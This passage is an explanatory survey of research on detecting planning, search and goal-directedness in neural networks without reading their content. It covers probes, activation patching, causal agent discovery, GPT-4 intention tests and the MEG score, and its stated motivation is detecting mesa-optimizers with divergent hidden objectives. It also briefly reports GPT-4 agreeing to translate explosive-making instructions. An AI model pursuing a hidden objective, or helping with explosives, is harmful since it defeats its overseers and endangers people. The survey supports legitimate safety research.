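# Detecting search and optimization inside neural networks without reading their content

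## What it means to look for search inside a network

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of numbers called weights to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs score well, so even the network's makers do not know how the resulting program works. Whether any of these programs plan is an open question. A network that gives a good answer may have worked through possible futures first, or it may have learned which kind of answer goes with which kind of input.

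Two chess networks can make the same strong knight move in the same position for different reasons. One works out the opponent's likely reply and the move after that, and ranks the knight move highest because of where it leads. The other has learned to recognize a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and that a fork is usually worth having. It can detect the fork's geometry on the current board without computing anything about the next one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) starts from this contrast.

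Nobody could tell the two networks apart from the outside on that one position. Watching more games would help only up to a point, because a large enough stock of shortcuts can cover a great many positions. So researchers look inside the network, or interfere with it, to find signs that comparing futures would produce and shortcuts would not. Some try to do this without first decoding what the network's internal states represent.

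### Plans, look-ahead and search

The fork-spotting network uses a heuristic, a shortcut that maps features of the present situation to an action without considering future steps. The other network uses look-ahead, which means it chooses the present move using a representation of future ones. A plan is a sequence of future actions that a system represents internally before it acts. Look-ahead can follow a single plan, but search requires generating several candidate plans or solutions, evaluating them and selecting one. Jenner and colleagues claim only that their chess network looks ahead along one line of play. They list as a limitation that they did not test whether it compares lines, a question Cruz (2025) later took up in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

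Internal optimization is any computation inside a trained network that improves a candidate answer by some internal measure. It includes search but is broader. The boundaries of the term are unclear. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that an image classifier also narrows a huge range of inputs, layer by layer, to one label, and that this does not seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about.

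Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and if it explicitly represents that function. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on what its behavior achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and picked a good one. An observer could still credit the cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so Hubinger and colleagues put little weight on objectives inferred from behavior alone.

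In machine learning, the training process takes the place of the designer, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimizer. Training may sometimes produce a network that itself runs an optimization process toward some objective. Such a network is called a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", the counterpart of "meta"). The safety concern is that its objective may differ from the training objective. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper uses a very mechanistic definition.

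A narrower set of definitions comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level with one careless push. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate a causally represented plan from search. A network has a causally represented plan if it meets two conditions:

- *Prediction.* Some simple model m, such as a logistic regression, can take the network's present internal state z_t together with a hypothetical later state of the puzzle s_k and give the action the network will take there, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average.
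- *Causality.* When researchers modify z_t so that m gives a different plan, the network's later actions change to match.

Taufeeque and colleagues require search to be a process that generates multiple partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The distinction between having a plan and searching matters to them because they found strong evidence for a plan in their network and very little for search.

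*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied the same type of network and used a third definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) have usually reserved "planning" for agents that consult an explicit world model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from actions. Bush and colleagues accept prediction by any method. They count avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation, and do not require the agent to hold rival plans side by side with a value attached to each.

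Whether a network counts as doing search can depend on which of these definitions is used. Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a crate to a door by either the north aisle or the south aisle, and a pallet sometimes blocks one of them. Three different networks can drive the robot. The recall network recognizes the floor layout from training, loads a memorized list of moves into its internal state and follows the list. The repair network generates one route, checks it for blocked squares and adjusts it until it is clear. The comparison network generates both routes, predicts how long each will take and picks the faster one.

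| Network | Optimizer (2019 definition) | Causally represented plan | Search (Sokoban definition) | Planning (three conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | no | yes | no | no |
| Repair | arguable | yes | no | yes |
| Comparison | yes | only if a simple model can read the routes | yes | yes |

The recall network has a plan in the full causal sense, since editing the list reroutes the robot, but it evaluates nothing. The repair network performs internal optimization, because each pass improves the route. It is also an optimizer in the 2019 sense if its check for blocked squares counts as an explicitly represented objective function, which is debatable. The comparison network searches, but if it stores its two routes in a code that no simple model can decode, it has no causally represented plan, because that definition depends partly on the model used for decoding.

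Work on language models has added further definitions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning if an internal representation causes it to write a specific later word and also shapes the text before that word so that the word will fit. For example, a model that already represents "accountant" writes "an" where it would otherwise write "a". A model can meet both conditions without considering or evaluating alternatives, so a positive result means little unless the reader knows which definition the experiment used.

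### Structure and content

In this literature, the content of an internal state is what the state is about, such as a named goal, an object or a concept. Anyone who describes the repair network's hidden numbers as "a route to the door" is already reading their content. Researchers can learn a good deal without doing so, by studying which parts of a network feed which, how many steps of computation an answer needs, where information travels, and how the output changes after an intervention. A structural signature is a feature of wiring, timing or information flow that suggests search without revealing its aim. A causal signature is a pattern of responses to intervention that suggests search or agency.

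Experimenters can study timing without decoding any activations. For example, the Sokoban network solves more puzzles when they make it wait a few steps before its first move. This suggests planning but does not establish it, since extra time might also help a set of heuristics settle. As for wiring, NicholasKees and janus argue that a general-purpose search has to take its target as an input, so one might expect to find a reusable search component and separate machinery that supplies the target. An investigator could in principle spot this separation before knowing what the target is.

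Methods that look for search without reading a network's content still make assumptions about that content, some more than others. Jenner and colleagues assumed that activations tied to a board square carry information about that square, and they had to know on which square the best future move would land, but they did not have to specify what their chess network values in a position. Bush and colleagues assumed more. They guessed in advance two concepts that the Sokoban agent might plan with, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off a square. They also assumed that the agent stores each concept locally and in a simple linear form.

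The main reason to want a test that relies little on content is that it might still work when a model's concepts have no human names. Strong chess players remember real positions well because they compress groups of pieces into single units, and a trained network may compress its problem in ways that match no human vocabulary. NicholasKees and janus expect such compressed representations to be harder to detect, because compression removes the regularities that distinguish a representation from noise. If investigators must name a model's concepts before they can tell whether it searches, they will miss the models with the strangest concepts. A test based on the shape of the computation might catch those models, and anyone worried about mesa-optimizers would benefit from learning even just that something in a network is comparing options.

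### Probes, patching and ablation

Most of the evidence comes from three techniques, which a toy example can illustrate. A robot leaves a room in two moves. The exit is either at the upper left, so the robot must go left and then up, or at the lower right, so it must go right and then down. In the training data, every room with an upper-left exit happens to have a dark floor, and every room with a lower-right exit a light one.

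Just before the robot's first move, two units in its network each produce a number from the input, called an activation. Unit A's activation is 1 if the second move will be up and 0 if it will be down. Unit B's is 1 if the floor is dark and 0 if it is light. In the look-ahead version of the network, the first move depends on A, and the robot goes left when A is 1. In the shortcut version, the first move depends on B, and nothing in the network uses A, because the network computes the second move again when it is time to make it. The robot escapes from every training room with either version.

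A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some quantity from a network's activations. To build one, an experimenter runs the robot through several hundred rooms and records A and B before the first move, then the robot's second move. The experimenter then fits a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results for each possible second move and picks the move with the highest total. The experimenter tests the probe on new rooms.

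The probe scores 100% on both the look-ahead version and the shortcut version, even though the robot's first move in the shortcut version does not depend on A. It would also score 100% on B alone, because floor color and second move are perfectly correlated across the rooms. So a successful probe shows that information about a future move can be read from the network, but not whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

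This problem occurs in practice. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal number of ordinary mixed-tense pairs and 50% for blind guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word representations. When training started from random representations instead, accuracy for that type of network fell to about 61%, still above chance.

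Researchers have several ways to make a probe more trustworthy. They can train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, to check that the probe isn't computing the answer itself. They can train it on random labels, a control that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes for probes that merely memorize words. They can also change the network's activations instead of only reading them. Taufeeque and colleagues shift the activations until the probe's output changes, then check whether the network's action changes too. For one probe that predicted well, the action changed with the output in only about one case in twenty.

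A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a network can hold information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

Activation patching directly tests whether the network uses a unit's value. An experimenter runs the robot in a lower-right room and saves the value of unit A, which is 0. The experimenter then runs it in an upper-left room and overwrites A with the saved 0, changing nothing else. In the look-ahead version, the robot now goes right, into the wall, so its first move depends on A. The shortcut version still goes left. Patching B instead reverses the two results.

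*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of the copying matters. Putting an activation from the altered case into the normal run ("noising") tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behavior. Putting the normal activation into the altered run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Suppose a third version of the robot goes left if A or B is 1. Noising A changes nothing, because B is still 1, and a careless experimenter would conclude that A has no role. Denoising A reveals its role by making the robot go left again. If the robot went left only when both units were 1, noising A would reveal its role, but denoising A alone would not.

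Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter removes a component, typically by setting its activation to zero, and looks for damage. With A set to zero, the look-ahead robot fails in every upper-left room but still succeeds in every lower-right one, where A was already zero. The usual alternative is to substitute the average, which here would be 0.5 if the two kinds of room are equally common. A never takes that value in normal operation, so the robot's resulting behavior may reveal little about how it normally works. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this objection to both zeros and averages and describes substituting an activation from another real input instead.

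Patching also lets the experimenter choose what to vary. To find where a language model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question fixed. Zeroing the same activations would disturb all three. Both techniques can understate a component's importance, because some networks have backups that take over when a main component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

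Reading a network's activations and intervening on them can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the network that correspond to the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, using "planning-compatible representations" for what probes detect and "causally active planning sites" for what patching confirms.

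Even a successful patch doesn't establish what unit A represents. The toy case stipulated that A stands for the second move, but a real experimenter can't assume this. In every training room, "the second move is up" coincides with "the exit is at the top", so a patch that redirects the robot is equally good evidence that the robot is using a fact about the present room, which would not be look-ahead. To separate the two, the experimenter would have to build a room with a high exit and a wall that forces the robot down first, then check whether A is 0 or 1.

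## Discovering agents by experiment on a causal model

An experimenter can change the world around a network and watch whether its behavior adapts, without working on the network itself as probes, patches and ablations do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that maps a system's observations to its actions.

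A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The test requires no access to activations. A system that chooses actions by comparing their outcomes should respond when those outcomes change, so adaptation is an obvious candidate for a causal signature of search. However, adaptation corresponds to search less closely than it appears to, and trained networks don't fit the definition neatly.

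### A mouse on ice

The paper's working example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse lands on the square it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite one. Cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

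A mouse that goes right can succeed in two ways: it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Going left succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the move will go left. They also swap if the ice is very slippery (p = 0.25) and q is still 0.9, because the mouse is then more likely to reach the right side by choosing left and slipping. In general, the probability of success is higher for going right than for going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so making both changes at once would make right the better choice again.

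A causal graph represents such a situation with a dot for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. Here the mouse's choice D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, an experimenter forces the first to change (an intervention), holds every variable except these two fixed, and checks whether the second responds.

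The graph D → X → U does not include p, q or the mouse's policy, so it leaves out what makes the mouse an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the slip rule, with parameter p. The mechanism for the cheese is the rule for where it tends to lie, with parameter q. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. The result is called a mechanized causal graph, and it can have arrows between mechanisms. In this graph, arrows run from the slip rule and the cheese rule to the policy.

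Those two arrows point against the order of events. The mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese, yet the rule for the cheese affects the rule for choosing. Causal modelers often assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the physical law relating temperature to altitude is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents violate this assumption, and Kenton and colleagues find agents by looking for such violations.

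Intervening on a mechanism is different from intervening on an ordinary variable. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, the mouse has no chance to adapt. To change the mechanism, the experimenter has to change where the cheese is usually placed and let the mouse learn over many rounds. Once the mouse's behavior has settled, the experimenter records its new policy.

### Telling a goal from a means

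The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only because position leads to cheese. Kenton and colleagues use two more interventions to separate goals from means.

In the first, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it affects and checks whether the policy still responds to that variable's mechanism. To do this for position, the experimenter delivers the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, so the arrow from the slip rule to its policy disappears. The cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the arrow from the cheese rule to the policy remains.

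The second intervention cuts the choice off from its effects. Whatever the mouse chooses, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which square to put it on. Moving the cheese then makes no difference to which choice is better, and the mouse stops responding to it. This time, the cheese counts as a goal only if the arrow from the cheese rule disappears. A mouse that kept turning toward the cheese when turning could not get it there would be responding for some reason other than the consequences of its choice.

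An edge between mechanisms is "terminal" if it remains after the first cut but disappears after the second. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from the cheese rule to the policy. Kenton and colleagues label the variable at the start of a terminal edge a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, and the variable at its end a decision. So getting the cheese is the utility, and going left or right is the decision. Position has no terminal edge, so it is a chance variable.

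### From experiments to a list of agents

Two algorithms carry out this procedure. Algorithm 1 builds the mechanized graph. For each ordered pair of variables, it holds the rest fixed, varies the first, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes. The mouse's world has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are thirty pairs to test. The algorithm then applies the two cuts to each arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal arrows.

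Algorithm 2 takes only the finished graph as input. It uses terminal edges to identify decisions and utilities, and treats all other variables as chance variables. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent. If X causes Y and Y causes Z by ordinary physics, no mechanism responds to any other, and the algorithm finds no agents.

A common design in reinforcement learning shows why the grouping matters. A critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Suppose the environment starts responding to actions differently while the critic's predictions stay fixed. The actor's choices don't change, because its score depends only on those predictions. If the critic's predictions are allowed to change, they do adapt, because the critic's score depends on matching the real reward. The algorithms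 therefore identify two agents with different goals. Paul Christiano pointed out that a modeler could reasonably draw the actor as a passive component. The resulting one-agent diagram wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment, even though the actor and critic together act to increase reward.

Kenton and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that the two algorithms recover exactly the right decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions:

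- *Separate agents.* Every agent has at least one decision and one goal. Its decisions lead to its own goals, and these links form a single cluster that no other agent shares.
- *Optimal adaptation.* Whatever mechanism the experimenter changes, each agent finds out and responds with its best available policy, given what the other agents do.
- *Consistent tie-breaking.* An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
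- *Nothing else adapts.* Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- *Full control.* The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, as long as no chance is involved.

The paper describes the last four as "more benign" than the first, which fails in some cases of interest. If a robot and a human work toward one shared goal, Algorithm 2 merges them into a single agent. If one agent's choice affects its own payoff only through another agent's reaction, the algorithm misses the first agent.

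Optimal adaptation and full control look harder to achieve with an actual neural network. A trained network is rarely optimal even in its training environment, and less so in every altered version of it. An experimenter who gave up early could not tell a mouse that adapts slowly, or only to large changes, from a rock. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the algorithm will still find a decision. The causal model must include the goal or some step toward it, and that variable must matter enough to shape behavior. The experimenter must also be able to change which policy is best in a way the system can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the algorithm may also report decisions that don't exist.

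Full control is realistic in a simulator, where a programmer can rewrite the physics, but close to impossible for a system that deals with the public. The experiments can also take a long time. zac_kenton (2022), the paper's first author, estimated in reply to a reader of the forum summary *Discovering Agents* that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but the published procedure may have to try every combination of the other variables' values for each pair. Ten two-valued variables make 90 ordered pairs, with up to 256 settings of the remaining eight for each. If the system is a network that adapts only through training, every new setting of a mechanism can also require a new training run.

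Tom Everitt, another author, replied in the same discussion that the work's main value is conceptual and that whether the algorithms are practical hardly matters. He apparently also wrote a follow-up comment in the *Discovering Agents* thread, conceding that an algorithm for listing all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet" and arguing that an experiment can clarify thinking even if nobody runs it.

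The paper's example of a content recommender supports him. One worry is that recommenders will nudge users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. Under this design, the recommender may still adapt to how its users can be influenced. If the developers fitted the user model to past clicks, the way people respond to recommendations affects the model's predictions, and the recommender's policy adapts to those predictions. The mechanized graph shows this chain, but an ordinary causal graph makes the design look safe because it has no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the risk exists by thinking through the interventions, without running any.

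### Choosing the variables

The modeler has to choose the variables for both algorithms, and the answer depends on them. If the mouse's graph leaves out the cheese and includes only choice and position, nothing in the model is downstream of position. The policy's response to the slip rule then passes both tests, and the algorithm identifies being on a particular square as the mouse's goal. In general, when the true goal is missing from the graph, the algorithm labels whatever directly causes it as the goal.

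Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables affects what counts as the decision and the goal. Their example is a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeler leaves out correctness instead, the goal becomes a certain kind of thermometer. They consider all three descriptions reasonable. zac_kenton expects that switching to coarser variables usually won't change whether a model contains any agents, though it may change their number and the labels. He says he has no results on this.

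Ryan Carey, commenting on the summary, raised a more basic difficulty. Before applying the definition, someone has to divide the physical system into mechanisms and ordinary variables, and so decide what counts as a policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight reflects a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

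Everitt answered that repetition supplies a natural division. Suppose a gambler repeatedly chooses among the same slot machines and collects a payout each time. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. Removing the first round's choice and payout from the graph leaves a direct arrow from the payout rule to the gambler's policy. Merging the two rounds then gives the kind of mechanized graph the algorithms need. This answers Carey when there are many similar rounds and the system learns between them, but it helps less when the system changes its approach partway through a round.

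Later writers disagree about how much this relativity matters. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any attribution of agency depends on four arbitrary commitments: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables determine whether it is the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behavior count as meaningful adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

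Kenton and colleagues' account is less relative than that objection suggests, because once two modelers agree on the variables and on how to measure and change them, the experiments determine the rest. But the choice of variables is a problem for anyone hoping to detect a goal without assuming what it is. Although the method does not decode activations, the modeler must guess what a system might care about in order to include it in the graph, and in that sense the method still depends on content.

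### Stances, compression and search

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we can treat something as an agent when it is useful to understand its behavior as an attempt to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues describe their own definition as either an alternative to Dennett's or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads him. Their definition relies on adaptation, which an experimenter can check for, while usefulness depends partly on the observer.

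In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues used compression to make the intentional stance precise. On their account, a system is an agent if an objective function allows a much shorter description of its behavior. For example, a thousand moves through a maze might shrink to "takes the shortest route to the cheese". Kenton and colleagues see two problems with this. First, the mouse on the ice makes a single two-way choice, and "goes right" is already too short to compress much further. Second, the compression test uses only a system's actual behavior, and the rock in the pipe perfectly fits the objective of reducing the flow. Widening the pipe shows that the rock does not adapt to that objective, which would then require a larger rock.

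Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap fails this test too, because it would stay the same if the bottle's neck were wider. The causal definition and theirs give different results in less trivial cases, because the causal one doesn't restrict how a system adapts. A mouse that learned to go left from a hundred rounds of trial and error, without ever representing a future square, would pass, and so would one that worked out the odds.

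The test can also miss search when a planner's world model cannot change. A conventional chess program examines millions of lines of play under rules its programmers wrote in. If someone changes how the knight moves without updating the program, it will keep searching under the old rules. Because its policy does not adapt, it is not an agent by this definition, even though it searches.

### The frozen policy

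Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent because it does not adapt when the effect of its actions changes. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall will keep switching it as before, and the room will get colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore form a system that does adapt, and that system is an agent.

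*Discovering Agents* applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the network's weights stop changing, and in most cases its policy would change only if someone retrained it in a different environment. The paper therefore counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy. It calls this an important insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Everitt extended the idea to Carey's reflex, which inherits its agency from evolution because it would be different if humans had evolved in another world. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them, and said that his thoughts on these were only half-developed.

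This is a serious limit for detecting mesa-optimizers. A test that counts the training process as part of the agent will tend to find the training objective, which the developers already knew, rather than the trained network's own objective.

In the simple video game CoinRun, a test that includes training can identify a different goal from a test of the finished network. The player crosses a level from left to right, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin that normally sits at the far right end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier experiments in which a network trained on such levels learned to head for the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the network ignored the coin and kept going. Other networks, trained on levels with coins in many places, did pursue the coin. Changing where the coins lie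 during training therefore changes the learned policy, so a test that includes training would identify the coin as the goal, while a test of the first network after training would not, because that network ignores the coin.

### Adapting within a context

Large language models are a complicated case because they can change their behavior without any change to their weights. A user can describe a new situation in the prompt, and the model will often act accordingly for the rest of the conversation. In the 2023 post *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2022 paper, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A species facing cold weather grows thicker fur over many generations, while a person puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and they place language models high on Dennett's scale of adaptive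 agents, partly because the models "can be taught some things in the prompt".

Whether such a model escapes the frozen-policy problem depends on how we define its policy. If the policy is the complete mapping from every possible text to a reply, it is frozen, and the prompt is just another observation. If the policy is how the model behaves for the rest of a conversation once the prompt has described the situation, it does adapt. The 2022 definition does not specify which reading applies. A long critique in the *Discovering Agents* thread addresses this gap. Its objection is that the formalism treats mechanisms as fixed within a single interaction, although people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event.

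Ward and colleagues adopt the second reading. They start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to act as it does. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. To apply this idea without looking inside a system, they represent an adaptive agent as a "policy oracle", a function that takes any intervention on the environment and returns the policy the agent would then follow. They prove that this behavioral test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains from the change.

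They then tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to seek emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin instead. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to call for help. In another trial, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 dropped hints about long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, the hints continued, so GPT-4 was not simply reacting to any mention of fruit.

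The test gave a misleading result in another trial. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, and refused because the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the French text described until the user named it, or the explicit mention may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In both cases, the added sentence affected the model by changing the wording of the prompt, as well as guaranteeing the outcome.

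The same weakness affects the successful trials. The heart-attack result could come from a model that weighs the effects of its reply, or from one that has learned a heuristic from many similar texts and stops recommending an ambulance once someone mentions that one is coming. A harder trial would copy the second cut from the mouse experiment by telling the model that nothing it writes will reach the user, then checking whether it still responds to news of the ambulance. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet their optimality condition, and that an observer's causal model has to match the system's own. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) extends their procedure from single conversations to custom benchmarks, which test whether a model's apparent intentions are consistent. Using more prompts makes a lucky result less likely, but it can't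 show whether consistent behavior comes from a goal or a heuristic.

A model that clearly adapts in context may still be pursuing a goal that someone else supplied, as GPT-4 was with "banana". *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this problem for research on deception in language models. It reserves "agency" for behavior driven by the system's own objective. When researchers give a model a deceptive objective and trace how the deception works, the objective they supplied is enough to explain what they see, whether or not the model has one of its own. The paper concludes that none of the experimental designs it tested can establish where the objective came from, and that its authors know of no other experiment that has. Showing that a trained network is a mesa-optimizer with a divergent objective would require establishing that objective's origin.

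## Scoring goal-directedness and extracting a world model from behavior

The causal test for agents gives a yes-or-no answer, and few people could run it on a real system. Two later lines of work, by several of the same researchers, also don't use activations. One scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices. The other infers the rules of an environment from the choices of a competent agent acting in it.

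### Predicting choices from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The score depends on a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A policy scores high if assuming that it pursues that function predicts its actions much better than assuming that it acts at random.

The prediction has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. For every average utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) The result is a family of predictions that covers every level of competence, and the score uses the member that fits best:

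MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ]

Here π is the observed policy, and the sum runs over its decisions D. Pa_D is what the agent can observe at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The maximum is over the family of predictions, π^maxent.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way. It gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. If it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction in the family gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions under this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin-toss prediction gives an average of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms). A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one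 that does so half the time scores 0.

The score measures how strongly the behavior supports a goal over chance. A single choice that scores 0.69 nats is weak evidence, because the observed move is only twice as likely under the goal hypothesis as under a coin toss. After ten such choices, the whole sequence is 1,024 times as likely. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, which makes scores from different tasks hard to compare.

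A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the family includes policies that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and they note that such scores can be made negative if preferred. They also prove that rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged and that the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect.

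Unlike the causal definition of an agent, MEG does not require the modeler to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables. It also measures goal-directedness by degree and is computable for small problems. Its main weakness, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, is that it covers only the situations the policy encounters. On ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin lies at the far end, the score could hardly distinguish a network whose goal is the coin from one whose goal is the end of the level. They suggest that computing it after interventions on the environment might help.

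### When the goal is unknown

An investigator looking for a hidden goal doesn't know which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues therefore score the policy against a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. For the mouse, the only relevant difference between functions is whether they assign more utility to getting the cheese, more to missing it, or the same to both. In larger environments, a neural network represents the utility function, and an algorithm adjusts the network to predict the policy as well as possible. The algorithm may stop at a function that is only locally best, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score.

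The class of utility functions has to be restricted, because for any deterministic policy, some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes and so predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would be uninformative for this reason. The investigator has to choose target variables other than the actions, and if the system's goal depends on a variable left out, the score may be misleadingly low.

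A theorem in the paper reduces this problem. If a set of intermediate variables screens off the decision from the goal, the policy scores at least as high for those variables as for the goal. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed toward intermediate outcomes tomorrow, so an investigator could detect its goal-directedness without knowing its final goal. However, MEG cannot distinguish such a means from an end, whereas the causal test could with its two cuts.

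MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and must reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upward. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment they enlarged the goal region, which makes the task easier, and scored the optimal policy for each size.

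| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

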